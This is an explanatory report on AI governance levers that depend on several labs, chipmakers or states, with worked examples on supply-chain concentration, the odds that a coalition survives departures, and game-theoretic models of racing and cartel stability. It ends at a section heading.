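# AI governance levers that depend on several firms or states, and what happens when one leaves

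## What these levers are and what it means for one to hold

AI governance covers the laws, contracts and private decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One actor can use some of these levers alone. For example, a company that trains AI models can delay its next model without asking anyone. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did this when it moved the start of training from November 2026 to January, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). An industry-wide limit on how fast AI may improve needs every leading lab to take part. If one lab carries on at full speed, the others have to decide how long they will tolerate it.

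*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sorts its proposals by who would have to act. Amodei commits Anthropic, acting alone, to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the other frontier labs in democratic countries to take part (a frontier lab trains models at or near the highest current level of capability). They would also need some help from governments, because the law makes certain agreements between the companies difficult. A worldwide arrangement would need authoritarian governments to join too.

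Anthropic asked governments to make other labs match even the step it could take alone, because a firm can fully control a tool and still change little with it. On security, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong safeguards protect people only a little if its competitors release systems that criminals can exploit. States have a similar problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state which slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since Barnett allows that governments willing to accept much less certainty, for instance by relying on legal liability, would have less use for comprehensive monitoring. But for anyone who wants high confidence that nobody is training a dangerous model, it is hard to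 see how one state's promise could be enough.

### The basic terms

A *lever* is a means by which someone can change how people build or use AI, such as a government's power to refuse an export licence for a shipment of chips. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses the word in much the same way. It lists the levers that a developer can use alone, such as licence terms that limit what customers do with a model, separately from those that labs must coordinate, such as a joint pause triggered by test results.

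A single firm or state can apply and maintain a *single-actor lever* without anyone else's consent. For example, a lab uses one when it decides not to release a model it has trained. A *coalition lever* works only while several independent firms or states each do their part, as in a pact among labs to keep training runs below a certain size. A lever *holds* if it keeps having its effect even when someone would do better by dropping out.

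Members of a coalition are rarely equally important. A *pivotal member* is one whose departure alone makes the lever stop working. If every maker of chip-making machines agreed not to supply a certain buyer, the Dutch company ASML would be pivotal, because only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A *holdout* is an actor that withholds consent the arrangement needs, either to get better terms or to stay out altogether. For example, a cloud company is a holdout if it refuses to check its customers' identities until its rivals share the cost.

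*Defection* means breaking or leaving an arrangement, openly or in secret, to gain from the others' restraint. For example, a lab defects if it keeps training while its rivals observe a pause. Not every departure is a defection. A firm can go bankrupt, a court can forbid it to keep its promise, or a newly elected government can drop its predecessor's policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of President Trump rescinding President Biden's executive order on AI. The reason for a departure may matter less to the remaining members than its effect on the arrangement.

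The temptation to leave depends on the *outside option*, which is what a member would get by leaving, or what a buyer could get from a supplier outside the coalition. A lab turned away by three cloud companies has an outside option if a fourth will rent it the same chips.

### Who can withhold what

Most proposals for coalition levers involve *compute*, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them and an inspector can count them. A large cluster of chips also draws so much power that it is difficult to hide, and a small number of companies control several of the steps needed to make them.

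The AI supply chain begins with a machine that prints circuits on silicon. A fabricator buys the machine and uses it to make chips, usually to another company's design. Cloud providers fill data centres with the chips and rent them out. Frontier labs train models on chips they rent or own. Governments have some authority over each of these companies, but no single government has authority over all of them.

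| Actor | Examples | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of chip-making machines | ASML | It could refuse to ship new machines or to service old ones. |
| Chip fabricator | TSMC, Samsung | It could refuse to manufacture a particular customer's design. |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD | It could refuse to sell its AI chips to a buyer or a country. |
| Cloud provider | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | It could refuse to rent out chips, or cut off a customer in the middle of a job. |
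| Frontier lab | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | It could hold back a training run, a release or a user's access. |
| Government | United States, Netherlands, China | It could refuse an export licence or a permit to build or operate. |

The list leaves out some suppliers that could matter just as much. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the stacked memory beside the processor, and the packaging that joins the two, as at least as important as the processor.

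A supplier's power over everyone further along the chain comes from the lack of a substitute. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it. This power has little to do with price, because an input such as a refined mineral makes up a small part of the final product's cost. Even a steep rise in its price barely changes that cost, whereas losing the input altogether can stop production. Akimitsu also finds that the market becomes much more concentrated as one moves back from AI models towards machines and minerals, so a refusal near the start of the chain tends to need fewer participants than a refusal by cloud companies or labs.

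Timing limits all of these powers. A chip designer can refuse future sales but cannot easily recover chips it has already sold, and Barnett judges those considerably harder to track than new production. The problem is worse for models. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. A lab can withhold a great deal before it trains a model, but almost nothing once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and rejoining a pact later will not bring the weights back.

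Governments can also replace a set of promises with a legal duty, which none of the companies can do. If Congress passed the speed limit that Amodei (2026) asks for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an American lab could no longer leave by changing its mind. It would have to break the law, get the law changed or move abroad. The coalition problem would remain between countries.

### Three ways an arrangement fails

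A member can leave openly, either by announcing its exit or by doing in public what it had promised not to do. The usual worry about an AI treaty is that a member will leave in this way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the criticism that a state would gain too much in the AI race by abandoning the agreement, and discusses what the first side to defect would gain.

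A member can also cheat in secret while claiming to comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that countries may sign safety agreements and carry on through classified programmes or private companies. Suspicion can do some of the same damage even if nobody cheats. Barnett points out that a state that has honestly tracked all its chips must still convince its rivals that it has no others, and its military may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

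An arrangement can also fail when every member keeps its word, because outsiders supply what the members withhold. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few uncooperative states, but that enough untracked hardware in those states would make tracking infeasible. Smuggling has the same effect, since chips that members sold in good faith end up with buyers the members meant to exclude.

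These are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds enforcement measures because its methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and it aims export controls mainly at states that never joined. Similarly, an inspector can catch a cloud company that breaks a commitment, but will find no violation at a company that never made one.

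Economists who study cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict supply and raise prices, arrived at a similar list. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow reviewed a wide range of studies and identified the problems as coordinating members, preventing cheating, and keeping new firms out of the market. They found that new entrants and bargaining disputes were the most frequent causes of failure, although economists had long followed George Stigler in treating secret cheating as the main danger. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited because cartels are often illegal and some samples contain only those that prosecutors caught. AI safety coalitions also differ from cartels in what their members gain from restraint. Still, it would be a mistake for a coalition to look only for cheating and ignore potential new sellers.

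### The one-departure test

The *one-departure test* is a quick way to check a coalition lever. The test is whether, after one member leaves, the others are still bound, they still gain by complying, and the promise still reduces the risk.

In an invented case, three cloud providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, promise one another to refuse any customer who will not prove its identity. An unidentified customer wants to rent 30,000 AI chips for three months, enough for a large training run. Alder has 40,000 chips idle, Birch has 35,000 and Cedar has 10,000. No other provider has any to spare. While all three refuse, the customer cannot rent the chips it needs. Then Alder announces that it is leaving the agreement and takes the contract.

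Birch and Cedar are still bound after Alder left because each signed an unconditional promise. If the agreement had made the duty last only while all three complied, Alder's exit would have released the other two the same day.

Birch and Cedar now gain little by complying with the agreement. Before Alder left, each firm gave up a possible sale, and in return the customer could not train its model and no competitor got the business. Now Birch and Cedar give up the sale and Alder gets the money. They may have other reasons to keep refusing, such as their reputation with other customers or the fear of a lawsuit if the model does harm, and those reasons could be enough.

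Alder alone can fill the whole order, so the promise no longer reduces the risk from this customer. The arrangement therefore fails the test, and two firms remain under an obligation that costs them money without making anyone safer.

The result changes if Cedar leaves and Alder stays. Cedar can supply only 10,000 chips, so the same job would take about nine months, assuming the work spreads evenly over the available chips. The six months of delay are useful and might give someone time to find out who the customer is. Alder and Birch are therefore pivotal and Cedar is not, although all three signed the same promise. Anyone using the test has to run it separately for each member. Passing it for one member's departure also doesn't show what would happen if two left together.

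Secret cheating makes the answers harder to trust. Suppose Alder secretly serves the customer. Birch and Cedar are still bound, and as far as they know they still gain by complying, so they keep refusing. Only the question about risk can reveal the cheating, and only if someone checks what the customer can actually obtain instead of relying on what the members report.

The answer to that question can be "no" before anybody leaves, because some companies may never have joined. If a fourth company, Elm, had 50,000 idle chips and had never signed, the customer would have gone there in the first place. The real cloud market more closely resembles this case. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the largest global platforms, but also describes Oracle as an important supplier of large AI clusters, and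 Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as substantial in China and parts of Asia. If the three largest refused a determined customer, it would still have several other companies to try.

### Lasting is not the same as being good

A lever can pass this test for every member and still be harmful. The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's review lasted about five years on average, and some lasted for decades. When they succeeded, buyers paid higher prices for longer. Alder, Birch and Cedar could use the same agreement, with the same discipline, to shut out a new competitor or a journalist with a good reason not to give a name.

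This worry is more serious for compute, for the same reason that compute makes a good lever. Akimitsu notes that concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology gives lasting economic power, which tends to entrench itself. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour governing compute, list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among its risks. They suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, building in procedural safeguards and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover. Regular review is in some tension with durability, because it makes a control easier to correct if its members misuse it but also gives members convenient occasions to leave.

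## Counting the actors a lever needs

The agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar was easy to judge because the example stated which companies had idle chips and how many. In practice, someone has to list everyone whose cooperation the lever needs and everyone who could replace one of them.

The number of actors a lever needs depends on what the lever should achieve, so that has to be decided first. "Stop this buyer from getting 100,000 AI chips in the next two years" is a better goal than "keep chips from dangerous buyers" because it fixes an amount and a period. Many companies could probably supply a few hundred chips, but very few could supply 100,000, and new suppliers can appear if the period is long enough. Controls also give the excluded buyers a reason to build a separate supply chain, a problem that Sastry and colleagues call decoupling and list among the difficulties of governing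 compute.

If the lever is a refusal to sell, anyone who could replace a member has to join too. Elm, which had 50,000 idle chips and never signed, was as necessary as Alder. If the lever provides something, replacements help keep it working. For example, if five labs pay for a shared team of safety inspectors and one leaves, a sixth can take over its payments.

A finished AI chip needs printed circuits, memory and packaging, and none of these can substitute for another. Production therefore stops if every capable supplier at any one of these steps refuses to supply. If only some refuse, the others at that step can replace them. So it makes sense to look for the step with the fewest capable suppliers.

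### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with values as of July 2026, to measure most steps of the chain. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms with the same score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms.

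High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, makes a good worked example because only three firms sell it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 57% of the market in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The calculation is:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

This matches Akimitsu's figure. Dividing 10,000 by 4,174 gives 2.4, so these three unequal firms are as concentrated as 2.4 equal ones.

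| Step | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 firm |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 firms |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 firms |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 firms |
| AI models, by usage | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 firms |

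The last column often gives the wrong count of the actors a lever needs, because the index measures how a market is divided, while the effect of a refusal depends on who could serve the buyer being refused.

The two do agree at the lithography step, because nobody could replace ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. But refusing to sell new machines doesn't stop fabricators from making chips on the ones they already have.

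The score for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is less clear. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and Akimitsu's 8,100 is TSMC's 90% share squared. He leaves out the squared shares of small firms that his sources lump together, so his values are lower bounds for the market as he defines it. But a wider definition would lower the score. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that 28% of the world's 2026 capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would be "CoWoS-like". If other companies owned all of that, TSMC's share would be 72%, which would contribute 5,184 to the index.

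Other companies could also partly replace TSMC. TSMC's CoWoS packaging has been scarce since 2023, and customers have turned to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and taken an interest in Intel's alternative (TrendForce, 2026). By August TSMC had no packaging capacity left to sell and some orders were reportedly going to Intel's Malaysian operations, according to TrendForce News' *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026). In the short run, a shortage makes a refusal by TSMC more effective, because a buyer it turns away will struggle to find capacity elsewhere. But a shortage also gives TSMC's competitors a reason to expand, so a packaging lever that needs little more than TSMC's consent today could need the consent of three or four companies in a few years.

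Market shares in high-bandwidth memory have shifted quickly, while the number of firms has stayed the same. According to Counterpoint Research, Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and SK Hynix's fell from 64% to 50%. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The second-quarter shares give a concentration index of 3,913, slightly lower than before, but a refusal would still need all three firms if the buyer were small enough for any one of them to supply. China's CXMT is probably the company to watch. Its share of ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10% over the same year, though it does not appear in Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory.

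Estimates for design software differ more. Akimitsu gives the top three firms 74%, while Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens above 85%. That would raise the index from 2,030 to at least 2,400. The count for advanced chips is three on either estimate, because Kundojjala and colleagues also say that every advanced chip is designed with these three companies' software.

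The index is least useful for cloud providers. Akimitsu's 1,410 comes from the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which were 29%, 20% and 13%. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) puts them at 26%, 19% and 16% a year later, which gives 1,293. Adding the squared shares of all the smaller companies Haranas lists raises the index only to about 1,360, because a company with 2% of the market adds 4 points. But 2% of a market worth $168 billion a quarter is about $3.4 billion. CoreWeave is that size, and such a company might well be able to host a dangerous training run. These are shares of revenue, not of AI chips, so they can't settle how many providers would have to refuse. The number is probably well above three, and possibly above seven.

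For models, the number of actors depends on whether one counts firms or countries. Akimitsu puts the index for organisations that produce frontier models at around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. Grouping the same developers by country gives 5,539 for 2026, or fewer than two equal countries. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models, so 2025 is a safer guide. That year Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. Squaring those two percentage shares and adding them gives about 4,040, or two and a half equal countries. The term "frontier" is also used loosely here, since it covers 164 models in one year. A pact that covered only the most capable models would need fewer labs but would still need both China and the United States.

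### Firms that share a supplier or a government

A list of firms can make a lever seem to depend on more independent decisions than it does. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD compete with one another, but all three depend on TSMC to package their chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, citing DigiTimes, reports that Nvidia has reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS production for 2026, with Broadcom and AMD next. If the three designers promised to put a tracking device in every AI chip, they would also need TSMC to make and package the modified chips. If TSMC refused, none of the three could keep the promise.

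A government order can make several firms count as one actor. In 2025 the three big design-software firms each confirmed receiving a notice from the US Commerce Department, following reports that it had told them to stop selling to China without a licence, according to TrendForce News' *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). If the firms refuse sales only because Washington requires it, the refusal depends on one actor. That makes it easier to start, since three competitors don't have to negotiate an agreement, but one change of policy would free all three to sell again. If each firm had its own reasons to refuse, the count would be three, so it helps to ask what each would do without the order.

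Some companies also appear at several steps. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes how one firm can rent out infrastructure, develop models, invest in other developers and compete with its own customers. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier lab. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are now among the ten largest cloud companies. An agreement between five cloud providers and five labs might therefore have only seven or eight independent members, and it could lose both a provider and a lab if one company left.

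An analyst can find these links by writing beside each name the supplier, owner or government that could reverse its decision, then doing the same for those names. The list will probably still be incomplete. Akimitsu cites research finding that measured exposure to foreign disruptions understates the true exposure, because people overlook links far up the chain. For example, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, so a coalition of Western chip companies could depend on the Chinese government even if it had no Chinese members.

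### The odds that enough members stay

Once the list is reasonably good, simple arithmetic shows how fast the risk that someone leaves grows with the number of members. Suppose each member stays with probability 0.95 in any year, regardless of what the others do, and nobody who leaves comes back. The 0.95 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the yearly chance that a lab, a chipmaker or a government keeps an AI commitment.

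A member lasts five years if it stays five times in a row:

q = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

If the lever needs all five of its members, the chances multiply again:

q⁵ = 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.277

Each member has about a 77% chance of staying for five years, but the chance that all of them stay is only about 28%.

Now suppose the lever still works with four members. It survives if all five stay or if exactly one leaves. The chance that one particular member leaves and the other four stay is q⁴ × (1 − q), or 0.358 × 0.226, which is about 0.081. Any of the five could be that member, so the chance that exactly one leaves is five times as large, about 0.405. Adding the 0.277 chance that all five stay gives the lever about a 0.68 chance of surviving.

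The same reasoning works for any lever that has n members and needs at least k of them. For each number of members j from k up to n, count the ways to choose which j members stay, multiply by the probability of each way, and add the results:

P(at least k of n stay) = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n, and q is the yearly probability raised to the number of years. Since 0.95 is a guess, it is worth trying other values. These are the chances of lasting five years:

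| Yearly chance that each member stays | One actor alone | All five needed | Any four of five | Any three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

One spare member helps a lot, but if each member has a 0.95 probability of staying each year, the lever is still less durable than one that depends on a single actor. A lever that needs four of its five members is more durable than a single actor only when that yearly probability is above about 0.97. With two spare members, the coalition is more durable as long as each member is more likely than not to last the whole period. The comparison matters only if one actor could do the job alone, which is doubtful for most levers in this field.

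The table is better for comparing designs than for predicting how long any of them will last. At 0.95, a coalition that needs all five members would last about four years on average, which is close to the five-year average for the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed. The similarity is a coincidence, since those cartels varied in size and their members had different goals from those of AI labs.

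Real members also differ in reliability. If four members each stay with probability 0.99 a year and a fifth stays with probability 0.80, a lever that needs all five has a 0.27 chance of lasting five years, almost the same as with five members at 0.95. If any four are enough, the chance rises to 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the equal group, because the lever can survive losing the member most likely to leave. This works only if the unreliable member is not essential. If ASML were the unreliable member of a lever that relied on withholding lithography machines, four dependable partners would not help.

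### When departures are connected

The calculation so far assumes that members leave for unrelated reasons. The shared suppliers and governments described above make that unlikely. More than 90% of leading-edge chip fabrication takes place in Taiwan, so a war or an earthquake there could disrupt several members at once.

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of an event that removes every member, such as a court ruling that the pact is illegal. Suppose also that members leave for separate reasons less often than before, so that each member's overall chance of staying through a given year is still 0.95. The chance that all five members stay for five years then rises from 0.28 to 0.51, and the chance that at least four stay rises from 0.68 to 0.79, but the chance that at least three stay falls from 0.92 to 0.85.

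A shared danger can improve the odds for a lever that needs every member. Each member's total risk is unchanged, but more of it arrives at the same moment, which leaves fewer separate occasions for someone to leave. A lever that relies on spare members does worse, because the spares leave along with the rest. However many spares it had, its chance of surviving five years could not exceed 0.97⁵, or 0.86. If the 3% danger came on top of the original 5%, every coalition would do worse. All five members would last with probability 0.24, and at least four would last with probability 0.59.

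One departure can also cause others. A lab that keeps slowing down after a rival has sped up may lose customers, and its directors may ask why it is still complying. Suppose that from the year after the first exit, each remaining member stays with probability 0.80 instead of 0.95. The chance that the remaining four all stay through a given year then falls from 0.81 to 0.41, and the chance that at least four members last the full five years falls from 0.68 to about 0.43. If the first exit made everyone else leave at once, that chance would be 0.28, the same as for a lever that needs all five members.

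The number of members a lever can technically do without is only part of the answer, because a spare member helps only if the others would stay after someone left. Whether they would stay depends on what each gains by leaving, which this arithmetic takes as given.

### Backup levers

A designer can also look for a second lever that would do the same job if the first failed. If the two levers fail independently, and they last with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one survives is:

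1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B)

If two separate five-member pacts each need every member, the chance that at least one works is 0.48, which is better than the 0.28 for one pact alone but still poor. Pairing one pact with a lever that a single actor can apply gives 0.84, and two single-actor levers give 0.95. In this example, finding one dependable actor who could step in helps more than recruiting a second coalition of the same kind.

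These figures are too optimistic if the two levers depend on the same actor. TSMC could refuse to fabricate a chip or refuse to package it, but these are not backups for each other, because one decision by TSMC could end both. Depending on the same government has a similar effect. Suppose either of two firms could block a buyer alone, but only while one government permits it, and each of the three stays with probability 0.95 a year. The chance that the government and at least one firm stay for five years is then 0.774 × 0.949, or about 0.73, which is lower than the 0.774 for a single firm that needs nobody's permission.

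A backup also has to work in time. Suppose TSMC ended its refusal to package a buyer's chips, and ASML responded by refusing to sell TSMC more machines. The packaging lines would keep running, and the buyer could receive its chips long before the lack of new machines affected TSMC. A cloud provider that could cut off the buyer's access to rented chips the same day would be a more useful backup, unless the buyer could rent from another provider.

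## Working out what a member gains by leaving

A 0.95 chance of staying each year is only a guess unless it is based on what the member would gain by leaving. Game theorists usually start with two members and compare four payoffs for one of them. That member gets R (reward) if both comply, T (temptation) if it leaves while the other complies, P (punishment) if both race, and S (sucker's payoff) if it alone complies. Each payoff includes everything the member cares about, such as money, security and its share of any disaster.

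It makes sense to first compare R, a lab's payoff when everyone slows down, with P, its payoff when everyone races. If P is higher, the lab has no reason to join a pact, and monitoring won't change that. If R is higher, the members can gain from a pact together, and how hard it is to keep depends on the other payoffs.

### Three situations

Suppose two labs have agreed to slow down. Each table gives one lab's payoff, and the other lab faces the same table. The numbers are invented.

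In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does.

| This lab | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 5 | 1 |

If its rival complies, a lab gets 5 by racing and 3 by complying. If its rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying. So both race and get 1, although both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a lab would break the pact even if it were certain that its rival would keep it. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine or the loss of future cooperation.

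In a *stag hunt*, each lab prefers to comply as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

| This lab | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 5 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 1 |

Each lab does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is to comply or to race. If a lab thinks its rival will comply with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p from complying and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so complying is better when p is above one third. Reassuring each lab that the other will comply can therefore be enough to keep both in the agreement, which is never the case in a prisoner's dilemma.

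In a *weakest-link* situation, the least careful member determines everyone's safety. Suppose several labs each choose a level of care from 1 to 3. Each level a lab takes on lowers its own payoff by 1, and each level that all the labs reach raises every lab's payoff by 3.

| This lab's care | Others' lowest is 1 | Others' lowest is 2 | Others' lowest is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
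| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Each lab does best by matching the least careful of the others. An extra level of care is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that every other lab will reach that level. This condition is easy to meet with one other lab. With four others deciding independently, each must be about 76% likely to reach that level, and with nine others, about 88%. A lab that tries hard but makes mistakes does as much damage here as one that cheats.

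*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that safety in AI development may depend roughly on the weakest link, since even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe and the least cautious may decide the outcome. A pure weakest-link model is probably too pessimistic, because one lab's care can remove some of the danger even if others are careless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs whose risks add up. When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. When all three do so, it falls to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would.

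### Which situation labs and states are in

Published models disagree about what a member gains by leaving. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated programme, and assumes that exactly one will build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could replace human thinking in most work. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, countries tend to accelerate. When the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still accelerate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to supporters of racing, and objects that they may overestimate the prize and ignore how much their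 own racing encourages the other side.

Much of this disagreement is about whether T is higher than R, meaning whether a country would be better off racing alone and winning than under a shared pause, given that it might lose control of what it built. People who think loss of control is unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think it is likely will see a stag hunt.

The two sides may also have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading and a lagging state, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing any assurance. If they fear it somewhat less, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does too. If they fear it less still, both race. But in some cases the leader prefers to pause while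 the laggard prefers to race, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking. A treaty that only reassured each side that the other would pause would not change that laggard's preference. In the model, a race is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how the same two firms could move from one situation to another as the danger grows. In their model a lab's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Safety research advances at speed g, where a lab racing flat out has speed 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading lab gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. The outcome depends on two cutoffs for the rate of disaster:

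lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms earn more by both racing than by both keeping to the pace of safety research, so R is lower than P and a pact isn't worth keeping. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can be stable, much as in a stag hunt. Above 1, racing forever is no longer stable, because a firm would gain from a short slowdown even if its rival never slowed. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since firms then give up less growth by waiting for it.

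What people say about their own preferences is weak evidence. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and reports that Amodei agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. These answers fit a stag hunt, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to pause, and would have every reason to give the same answers.

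A member's conduct is more informative when it requires giving something up. A lab in a stag hunt should welcome inspectors in its own buildings, because it gets the outcome it wants by convincing its rivals that it is cooperating. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want inspectors at other labs but not its own. A lab's response to a delay in a rival's model is also useful evidence. Using the time for more testing suggests that R is higher than T, while moving its own launch forward suggests the opposite. For a weakest link, the relevant evidence is more about technology than motives, such as whether a model stolen from the least secure lab could do as much harm as one stolen from the best lab.

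T. Roussel and colleagues use polls and open letters to argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. This evidence probably does show growing concern among researchers and the public, but not what a government would do if it thought it was a few months from winning.

A lab's position in the race may also change its behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe play was linked to being behind and to what the opponent did. The researchers had not planned those analyses in advance, and each player's risk fell only on that player, so this evidence is suggestive at most. Still, a member's temptation to leave may change if it falls behind, so it would be unwise to rely on a single measurement taken while it is comfortably ahead.

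### When future losses outweigh the gain

Members in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each member complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races forever. A member that cheats gets T for L periods before the other finds out, and P in every later period. Let d be the discount factor, the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. It is lower for a member that is impatient or doubts whether the arrangement will still exist next period.

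A member that always complies gets:

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A member that cheats gets:

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d)

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, as in the first table, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. So d has to be at least 0.5 if the other member detects cheating after one period, and at least 0.5^(1/4), or about 0.84, if detection takes four.

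The chance that the pact ends for other reasons is a bigger threat than ordinary impatience. A firm that discounts money at 10% a year has a yearly d of about 0.91, and could tolerate a detection lag of several years with these payoffs. But if there is a 20% chance each month that a court, an election or a technical surprise makes the pact irrelevant, d is at most 0.8 a month. The pact could then survive a three-month lag (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but not a four-month lag (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

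Economics textbooks use the same condition for price cartels. Suppose n identical firms share a monopoly profit M equally, so R is M/n. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market, so T is M. After that a price war reduces profits to zero, so P is 0. If the others notice after one period, the condition is:

d ≥ (M − M/n) / M = 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. With a four-period lag, ten firms would need 0.97. Cartels with more members are harder to sustain because each member has a smaller share to protect and more of the others' business to take. The formula fits AI only loosely. Cedar could not have taken the whole market with 10,000 idle chips, and a lab that cheats on a slowdown would not immediately win all its rivals' customers. A capacity limit like Cedar's lowers T, which makes cooperation easier to sustain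 than the formula implies.

### What faster detection can and cannot do

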